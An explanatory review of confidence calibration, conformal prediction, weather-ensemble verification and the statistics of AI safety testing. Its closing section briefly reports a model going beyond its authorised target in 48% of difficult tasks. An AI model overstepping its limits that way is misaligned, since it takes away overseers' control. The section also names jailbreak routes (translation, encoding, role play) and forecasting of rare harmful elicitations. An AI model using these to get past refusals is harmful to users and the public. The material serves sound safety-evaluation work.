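Calibration training on maths clearly helped in other subjects, but calibration was usually still worse there than on maths. With RLCR, the larger model's ECE was 0.029 on maths and 0.144 on trivia, so a developer who tested it only on maths would have underestimated its calibration error on trivia by a factor of about five. The 30B model's result on GPQA is an exception, though that set has only 198 questions.

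A model can also have a low ECE on a new subject when its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. The 7B model's Brier score on GPQA was 0.246. Stating its average accuracy, 38.2%, for every answer would have scored slightly better, at 0.236. Choosing that constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows how little the model's confidence helped identify wrong science answers. On trivia, the model scored 0.173, much better than the 0.233 for a constant.

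Finlay and colleagues discuss SimpleQA separately because every method got only about 5% of it right. The discrimination scores therefore depend on relatively few right answers. The ECE mostly measures how low a model's average confidence is, since a model that always stated 5% would have an ECE of about zero. On the 30B model, a simplified DCPO had a lower ECE than CALIBER (0.374 against 0.399) but worse discrimination (0.599 against 0.673). All the models were badly overconfident on this set. Even the best of them, the 7B CALIBER model, must have had an average confidence of roughly 35%.

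In another experiment, the researchers swapped the two training targets. On maths, this barely changed the 7B model's ECE, which was 0.024 with the targets swapped and 0.028 without. On the unfamiliar sets, swapping raised ECE every time, from 0.093 to 0.123 on GPQA, from 0.082 to 0.128 on trivia and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Two training methods that look equally good on familiar questions can therefore differ greatly on unfamiliar ones. Finlay and colleagues suggest that estimating the chance of success first teaches a model to notice the subject and difficulty of a question, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

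### Learning from agreement

CALIBER needs training questions with known answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that needs only the questions. The model answers each question twice, and a small classifier learns to predict from the model's activations whether the two answers agree. The method then adjusts the classifier's scores to match how often the answers agree on a separate set of questions. For example, if the answers agreed on 60 of 100 questions with scores near 0.8, a score of 0.8 becomes a confidence of about 0.6. In use, the model answers each question only once.

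Hundreds of pairs of answers together show how agreement depends on the score, even though one pair reveals very little about a single question. The method can also adjust the model's token probabilities directly, without the classifier.

The researchers tested three kinds of shift on up to nine reasoning models. They calibrated on maths problems in some languages and tested on others, for example from Romance languages to non-Romance ones. They also moved between two maths tests and among three sets of science and trivia questions. These are the average ECEs:

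| Confidence measure | New languages | Other maths test | Other question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, adjusted | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Classifier, adjusted | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The classifier had the lowest error of the methods that generate only one answer in use. The shift still roughly doubled its ECE on maths, which was 0.046 when the calibration and test questions came from the same set. Without the shift, its ECE on the other questions was 0.119. The shift raised the ECE of adjusted token probabilities on maths from 0.045 to 0.140, which is higher than with no adjustment. Temperature scaling on the advert data also made calibration worse on inputs other than those it was fitted to.

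Agreement among 100 fresh samples avoids this problem because it uses no calibration data, but it costs 100 answers per question.

Most calibration tests use English, so they don't show whether calibration holds in other languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied eight model families in over 100 languages and found worse calibration outside English. Part of that gap may come from lower accuracy, which raises an overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence stays the same.

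Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, their adjusted confidence matches the rate at which a model agrees with itself. The proof assumes that the questions the model is later asked come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so it no longer applies if that distribution shifts. The proof also doesn't cover whether the answers are right. If a model agrees with itself 90% of the time on some type of question but is right only 70% of the time, a confidence that matches its agreement rate is 20 points higher than its accuracy.

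### Rewording and distraction

A smaller change in the input is a different wording of the same request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tests whether confidence stays the same when only the wording changes, and whether it moves when the meaning of the answer changes. The study compared ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models and four sets of factual questions, and defined three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Only versions that led to the same answer count.
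- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across sampled answers with the same meaning.
- Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

Suppose eight of ten sampled answers are "Paris", each with a confidence of 0.90, and two are "London", each with 0.85. Stability is a perfect 1, but sensitivity is only 0.05, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the confidence scores about which answer to believe.

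The real results were similar. On a set of science questions, robustness ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 and stability from 0.92 to 1.00, while sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. P(IK), which predicts success from the question alone, had no sensitivity because it has the same value for every answer to a given question. Stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.03, and P(True), which takes the answer into account, had 0.18.

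Ordinary calibration measures can miss this. In a simulation, the researchers gave every answer a confidence equal to the chance of answering that question correctly, without looking at the answer. These confidence scores had an ECE of 0.01 and a discrimination score of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0.

High robustness and stability mean little unless the confidence is also informative, because a model that always gives 95% confidence scores perfectly on both. The study was also a mild test, since it varied only the instructions and left the question unchanged. Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, because two different wrong answers should both get low confidence. A practical advantage of the measures is that computing them doesn't require knowing the right answers.

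*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses a model's reaction to misleading text to correct its confidence. The method asks the model to classify a text, then asks again with a distracting addition, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. It lowers the confidence according to how often the model changes its answer and how much its confidence moves. The answers that models changed most readily were also most often wrong. Across six models and seven tests, the method cut the average ECE from 23% to 7%.

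The method multiplies the original confidence by a number below 1, so it can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence. It fits two settings to marked examples from each task. The results therefore show that distraction is a useful signal within a task, but not whether a correction fitted to one task would work on another.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far try to assign a correct probability to one answer. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is as follows.

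1. Collect *n* questions with known answers that played no part in training. Say *n* is 99.
2. Give each question a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option. A high score means that the right option looked unlikely to the model.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. With α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
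4. For a new question, include every option whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to the four options of a new question, the set contains the first two options. The set is smaller when the model is more certain.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to occupy any of the 100 positions when one sorts all the scores together. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the right answer is in the set. (Ties can only raise the chance.)

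This proof holds even if the model's probabilities are uninformative, in which case the sets become large. But the 90% is an average over questions and over possible calibration sets, so coverage (the share of questions whose set contains the right answer) can be higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones.

### How the guarantee fails

If the new questions are harder, their scores tend to be higher than those of the old questions, and the proof no longer applies. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of at least 0.15 on only 70% of the new questions. The sets then contain the right answer 70% of the time, instead of the stated 90%.

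A model can score the same questions differently when its settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with a target coverage of 90%. They changed only the temperature and the precision of the model's stored numbers, which a company might reduce to save memory. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the models were calibrated and used with the same settings, but 63.9% when the settings differed, with a low of 50.8%.

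In the example above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the four probabilities from 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. The second option now falls just below the cut-off of 0.15 and drops out of the set, although the model itself has not changed. If that option was correct, the set no longer contains the right answer.

The size of the effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too large instead. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a safe remedy in which the company computes a threshold for each combination of settings and uses the largest. This restores the guarantee for all the settings the company has tried, but it makes the sets larger.

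### What reweighting repairs

When the mix of questions changes, one can give more weight to the old questions that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe the standard version, in which each calibration question *x* gets the weight

*r*(*x*) = P_use(*x*) / P_calibration(*x*).

Suppose a company calibrates a medical chatbot on 80 routine questions and 20 complicated ones. A threshold of 0.85 covers 76 of the routine questions (95%) and 14 of the complicated ones (70%), or 90% overall. If 60% of the questions in use are complicated, coverage would fall to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

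Each routine question gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each complicated one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The company then raises the threshold until the covered questions have 90% of the total weight. If a threshold of 0.95 covers 78 routine questions and 17 complicated ones, their weight is 78 × 0.5 + 17 × 3 = 90 out of 100. The company then admits every option with a probability of at least 0.05, which restores 90% coverage, apart from a small allowance for the new question's own weight.

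The company has to estimate the weights, because real questions don't come in two labelled kinds. It can train a classifier to tell calibration questions from questions in actual use. If the training set has equal numbers of both, a question that the classifier gives a 75% probability of coming from actual use gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The company needs a sample of the new questions for this, but nobody has to mark the new answers.

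This is difficult with text because two questions can differ in so many ways. A new question may resemble almost none of the calibration questions. Its own weight is then much larger than theirs, so the method returns every possible answer, which keeps the guarantee but isn't useful.

Lin, Li and colleagues convert each question into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and estimate the weights from the embeddings. They also replace the new question's weight with a fixed one, by default the largest weight of any calibration question. On MMLU, this gave more reliable coverage than the standard method when the subject changed. The method can still fail because of omitted variables, such as who wrote a question.

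Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, which means that the probability that a given answer to a question is right stays the same. This assumption is false for the harm classifier, because the same message is 90% likely to be harmful in the test but 0.9% likely in use. The company would have to weight harmful and harmless examples by how common each has become, instead of weighting messages by their content.

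Reweighting by question also doesn't help when something other than the question changes the model's probabilities. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a language model saw the answers of other AI agents before it gave its own. When the others unanimously gave a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions were the same. Coverage fell most, from 87% to 47%, on questions where the model had little confidence to begin with. The overall average an operator would monitor was still 76%.

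## How are models that generate images or weather forecasts tested?

A generative weather model's probabilities are easier to check than a language model's, because the outcome arrives within days and instruments record it. The model generates many possible futures from one starting point, and this set is called an ensemble. If 10 of the 50 futures in an ensemble include a gale in Lisbon on Thursday, the forecast probability is 20%. This is much like measuring a language model's confidence by how often its samples agree. A tester can collect a year's worth of 20% forecasts and check whether gales followed about 20% of them.

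### Scoring an ensemble

Many forecasts are of quantities such as temperature or wind speed. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, a test of cyclone forecasts, use a version that does not depend on the size of the ensemble. For members *x*₁ to *x*_N and an outcome *y*, it is

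CRPS = (1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − (1/(2*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|,

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different members. The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second is half their average distance from one another. Lower scores are better. With the first term alone, a forecaster would do best to put every member at the same middle value. The second term gives credit for spread, which makes an honest range of outcomes the best forecast on average.

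Two other measures test calibration. A rank histogram shows how often the outcome was higher than none of the members, one of them, two of them and so on. If the ensemble is calibrated, each of these *N* + 1 ranks is equally likely, so the histogram is flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the outcome often falls outside it and the histogram is U-shaped. If it is too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. The spread-skill ratio is

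√((*N* + 1)/*N*) × spread / error,

where the spread is the typical standard deviation of the members and the error is the root mean squared error of their average. The square root corrects for the small number of members. A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence.

For example, two ensembles of three members forecast the noon temperature on four days. One gives 19, 20 and 21 degrees every day, and the other gives 17, 20 and 23. The actual temperatures are 16, 18, 22 and 24.

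| Measure | 19, 20, 21 | 17, 20, 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the outcome | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Half the average distance between members | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| CRPS | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Days with 0, 1, 2 and 3 members below the outcome | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Spread-skill ratio | 0.37 | 1.10 |

Both ensembles have the same average, and the narrow one's members are closer to the outcomes. But all four outcomes fall outside its range, and its CRPS is worse. A real test would need forecasts for far more than four days.

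An ensemble of temperatures picked at random from past years' records for the same date would also have a flat histogram, as long as the climate had not changed, but its CRPS would be poor.

The "outcome" that a weather forecast is scored against is usually an analysis, a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere based on observations. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) point out in *GenCast* that treating one analysis as the truth favours narrow ensembles at short lead times. An ensemble that ignored all uncertainty about the current weather would get the best score for a forecast only minutes ahead.

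### GenCast and its successors

Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first machine learning model to clearly outperform the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a prediction of the global weather 12 hours ahead, guided by the two previous weather states. Running this process 30 times in a row produces a 15-day forecast, and starting over with different noise produces another member of the ensemble.

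In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) trained GenCast on data up to 2018 and tested it on the weather of 2019. Its CRPS was significantly better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Its spread-skill ratio was usually just under 1 and its rank histograms tended to be flat, so its calibration was about as good as ECMWF's.

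They also built a version that makes only one forecast from a given start and produced an ensemble by adding noise to the starting conditions. This ensemble's CRPS matched or beat the physics-based ensemble's on 82% of the combinations, but the new ensemble was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped histograms and ratios well below 1.

ECMWF launched its own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, in 2025 and upgraded it to version 2 on May 12, 2026. ECMWF trains the model with the CRPS as the loss, so the model learns directly how much its members should differ. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #185*, the loss compares just two members at a time. With only two members, the version of the score given above is 0 whenever one member matches the outcome exactly, however wrong the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced a slightly modified score that avoids such problems.

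ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the AI ensemble beats the physics-based one on most measures of accuracy and reliability. In tests of version 1 on weather from the year to March 2025, the AI ensemble was up to 25% better, but its forecasts for higher in the atmosphere were worse. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* compared both ensembles with weather station readings and found that the physics-based one was still better at forecasting wind near the ground.

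### Google DeepMind's cyclone model

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which has been making public forecasts since June 2025. Global weather data on a 28-kilometre grid smooth out a cyclone's strongest winds, so models trained only on such data tend to forecast storms that are too weak. The researchers also trained WeatherNext Cyclones on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For each test year, they retrained it on data up to the end of the previous year.

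For storms in 2023 and 2024, the average error in a cyclone's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its calibration depended on what it was forecasting:

- For position, the spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at most lead times, similar to ECMWF's ensemble and better than GenCast's.
- For maximum wind speed, the ensemble was slightly too narrow, though much better calibrated than the other two.
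- For rapid intensification, when winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, the forecast probabilities generally matched the observed frequencies.
- For the chance of dangerous winds at a particular place, the probabilities were generally good but slightly overconfident for the strongest winds.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the system now produces 1,000 members per forecast, up from 50 the year before. An event with a 1% chance is missing from all 50 members about 60% of the time, but would appear in about ten of 1,000. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%, which 50 members can't measure. Alet and colleagues found that, at that ratio of cost to loss, 1,000 members were more useful seven days ahead than 50 members were five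 days ahead.

Chalumeau and colleagues also found overconfidence in an operational version of GenCast and in FGN, a closely related Google model, when they tested both on cyclones from 2025. FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both AI models underestimated peak winds, and their rank histograms for wind were U-shaped at intermediate lead times, a sign that their ensembles were too narrow. The physics-based ensemble was too wide.

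Alet and colleagues scored each storm's maximum wind, which their model learned to predict from cyclone records, while Chalumeau and colleagues scored the wind at every point on a grid. Chalumeau and colleagues also chose only storms that reached hurricane strength. Selecting cases by their outcome can make even a calibrated ensemble look too weak, as Lerch and colleagues' example of economists and crashes showed. This selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms and its peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference.

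### Storms stronger than any in the training data

All these models had trained on strong cyclones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens without them. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another left out every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, roughly every sample with a Category 3 to 5 cyclone. A third left out the same amount of data, chosen at random from the samples without strong cyclones. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

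The two versions trained on strong cyclones forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without them barely went below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. Even when its forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from each of the other two versions reached Category 5 pressures, while every forecast from this version stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, so its ensemble gave no indication that a much stronger storm was possible.

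The model's training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because they form differently and have a different relationship between pressure and wind. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, so a storm that is new to a region can still resemble storms the model was trained on. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still predicted that unseen Category 5 storms in that ocean would intensify, and many of its forecasts had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

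FourCastNet makes one forecast from a given start, so it is not a probabilistic generator. Sun and colleagues created the ensemble by varying the starting conditions and using the five copies. The similar ensemble in the GenCast study was overconfident, which suggests that a true generator might have given a wider range. However, Ovadia and colleagues found that separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, whereas all five copies of FourCastNet made the same mistake.

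Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness, because they learn in a similar way. Chalumeau and colleagues did test generative models more recently, and found that their advantage over the physics-based ensemble was larger around cyclones than worldwide. But nobody had removed strong storms from those models' training data, so the test doesn't show whether they could forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

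### When unfamiliar images look probable

Many different pictures would be a right response to "a dog on a beach", so an image generator's output can't be compared with a later event, as a weather forecast can. Researchers have instead tested whether a model can recognise images unlike those it trained on. Some generative models assign every possible image a likelihood, a measure of how probable the image is under the model. A low likelihood might therefore indicate that an image is unfamiliar.

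Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that using a model's likelihoods to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. They trained three types of model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. All three gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

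The main explanation is that likelihood depends heavily on how simple an image is. In a plain area, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so a model that has learned the general patterns of photographs gives a mostly plain image a high likelihood whatever it shows. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images consistently had the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to have the lowest.

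This is possible because the most probable single outcome may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that one of them nearly always occurs, and anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect that the coin's chance of heads was higher than 60%.

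*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihoods are too far above or below those of the training data. This worked in several of the difficult cases, but an unfamiliar image with a likelihood similar to the training data's would still pass.

*Input complexity* corrects for simplicity instead. It converts the likelihood into the number of bits the model would need to store the image, then compares this with the size of the file that ordinary compression software produces. Suppose the model needs 10,000 bits for a dog and 7,000 for a house number, while the software needs 16,000 and 9,000. By likelihood alone, the house number looks more familiar. But the model needs 6,000 fewer bits than the software for the dog and only 2,000 fewer for the house number, which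 suggests that it has learned more about dogs. With this correction, likelihood detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best methods of the time, or better.

Uncorrected likelihood remains an unreliable warning sign. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the same failure for other pairs of image collections, especially when the unfamiliar images are simpler. The corrections work on the collections researchers have tried, so a developer who relies on a correction should test it on the kinds of unfamiliar image the system is likely to encounter. Diffusion models don't produce a likelihood directly, so the developer has to estimate it separately.

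### What daily verification provides

Weather forecasters publish their probabilities before the outcome exists, so it can't have leaked into a model's training data, and they learn the outcome of every forecast. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* plots the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the centre's physics-based ensemble as a 12-month running average, which shows whether an upgrade has improved the forecasts. Results can also arrive within a single season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported by early September 2026 that Google DeepMind's model was predicting the paths of that year's storms better than the official US forecasts.

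Most uses of language models have no comparable check. No instrument records whether a contract summary was right, and the person who asked for it may never find out. Some uses come closer, such as forecasting events or writing code that has to pass tests.

Even checking forecasts every day provides little evidence about rare events. A global forecast covers about a million grid points, but neighbouring points have much the same weather, and only a few Category 5 storms occur each year. If a model gives a 5% chance of a disaster on 100 separate occasions, anything from one to nine disasters would be consistent with good calibration. Good scores on ordinary weather can't substitute for the missing evidence. The FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones did as well as the full version on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of Category 5 storms, so routine scores would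 not have revealed its weakness before the first such storm.

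## How far do safety test results carry over to real use?

A company releasing a chatbot wants to know in advance how often it will do harm. A safety assessment therefore infers how a system will behave in use from how it behaved in tests. Many of these tests are red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for the inference:

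- The test has enough trials to tell an acceptable rate of harm from an unacceptable one.
- The test inputs represent those the system will meet in use.
- The good behaviour extends beyond the particular items in the test, so that passing means more than having learned to pass.

A larger test of the same kind helps only with the number of trials.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* prompts and gets no harmful responses. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3, and it is lower when *p* is higher. The tester can therefore give 3/*n* as an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate of harm.

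AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. At that rate, a chatbot that received a million such requests a day would give 5,700 harmful responses. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a harmful response.

The upper bound doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model's rate of harm is 0.1% or half that. A clean result on 520 prompts has a probability of 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is

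(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

If the regulator thought the two rates equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

The same test is much more informative about common harms. To distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold, which would take the regulator from 50% to 9%. Kaur calculated how many clean trials it takes to distinguish various rates from half those rates:

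| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is unsafe must fall before release depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, the odds must fall a hundredfold before release is worthwhile.

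The size of a test therefore limits the harms it can address. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. For a tenfold reduction, the rate must be at least about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers would need other evidence about any kind of catastrophic misuse whose rate falls below the limit, but doesn't claim that any particular kind is that rare, because the true rates are mostly unknown.

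For rare harms, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. When the choice is between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful response in 520 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30. Kaur also finds that a clean result is the stronger evidence when the rates are 1% and 0.5%. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure is then also evidence for the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, the tester would expect about five harmful responses.

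Comparing two models takes more trials than testing one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of harm has fallen from 1% in the old model to 0.5% in the new one.

Fewer trials are needed when the difference between models is large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A model with a 48% rate would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of passing all of 20 independent trials. The upper bound on the new model's rate still depends on the number of trials. With no failures, it would be about 6% after 50 trials and 0.3% after 1,000.

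### Trials that resemble one another

These figures assume that the trials are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because their writers produce groups of prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the others. If each group has *m* prompts and the correlation between outcomes within a group is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

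*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give about as much information as 153 independent prompts. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses in four cases. Four cases are 1.2% of the prompts, but users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the percentage of responses that were harmful. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640.

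A hundred prompts from an expert attacker count as only one trial if the attacker adapts each prompt to the model's previous response. But that trial can provide far more evidence than a fixed prompt. If an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. Testers therefore need to know how often an attack succeeds against both kinds of model, and Kaur found that developers hardly ever report this.

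### Requests unlike the test prompts

Even a perfect estimate of the rate of harm on test prompts applies only to similar prompts. Suppose a model responds harmfully to every request in a language that the test omits, and 5% of real requests are in that language. The test could find no harmful responses in a million prompts, even though the model would respond harmfully to at least 5% of real requests.

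Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for textual similarity to one another but only 0.057 for similarity to the users' messages. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

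A model can also learn to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Attackers have got past refusals by translating a request, encoding it or presenting it as role play. Training on prompts similar to the test can raise a model's score without making it much safer, just as training on reworded questions raised Olmo 3's scores on a reasoning test. Kaur therefore recommends that developers also report how consistently a model responds to different versions of the same request, and how well it resists kinds of attack that they held back from training.

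### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

A test that records only whether each response was harmful usually won't distinguish a prompt that produces harm once in 1,000 attempts from one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many responses, or calculate the probability of one specific harmful response from the model's token probabilities.

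The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow with the size of the set, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt. Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(*n*) usually follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln Q(*n*) by about the same factor. They fit the law to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend it to larger values of *n*.

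For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.001. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Extending the law gives:

| Prompts in use | −ln Q(*n*) | Riskiest prompt's probability of producing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

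The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

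Harm can also become likely even when no single prompt is especially risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%. When Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

Because the method uses probabilities instead of a count of failures, it can give information about harms that, by Kaur's calculation, counting can't measure. But it assumes that the power law still holds for prompts riskier than any in the test, and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. They suggest building the test set from past use and updating the forecast during deployment, which would reduce the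 problem but might reveal a shift in prompts only after it had begun.

### Counting responses before the first unsafe one

A model that responds safely to a prompt once can also respond unsafely when the prompt is repeated. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many responses to a prompt a model can generate before one is unsafe. If each response independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 are all safe. A company could use such an estimate to limit how many times a user can regenerate a response.

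Most prompts produce no unsafe response before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends with patients still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Davidov and colleagues adapt survival analysis to prompts. They train a model to predict how many safe responses a prompt will produce before the first unsafe one, then use a separate set of prompts and a version of conformal prediction to correct its predictions. This gives a lower bound on that number that should hold for a chosen share of future prompts, such as 90%.

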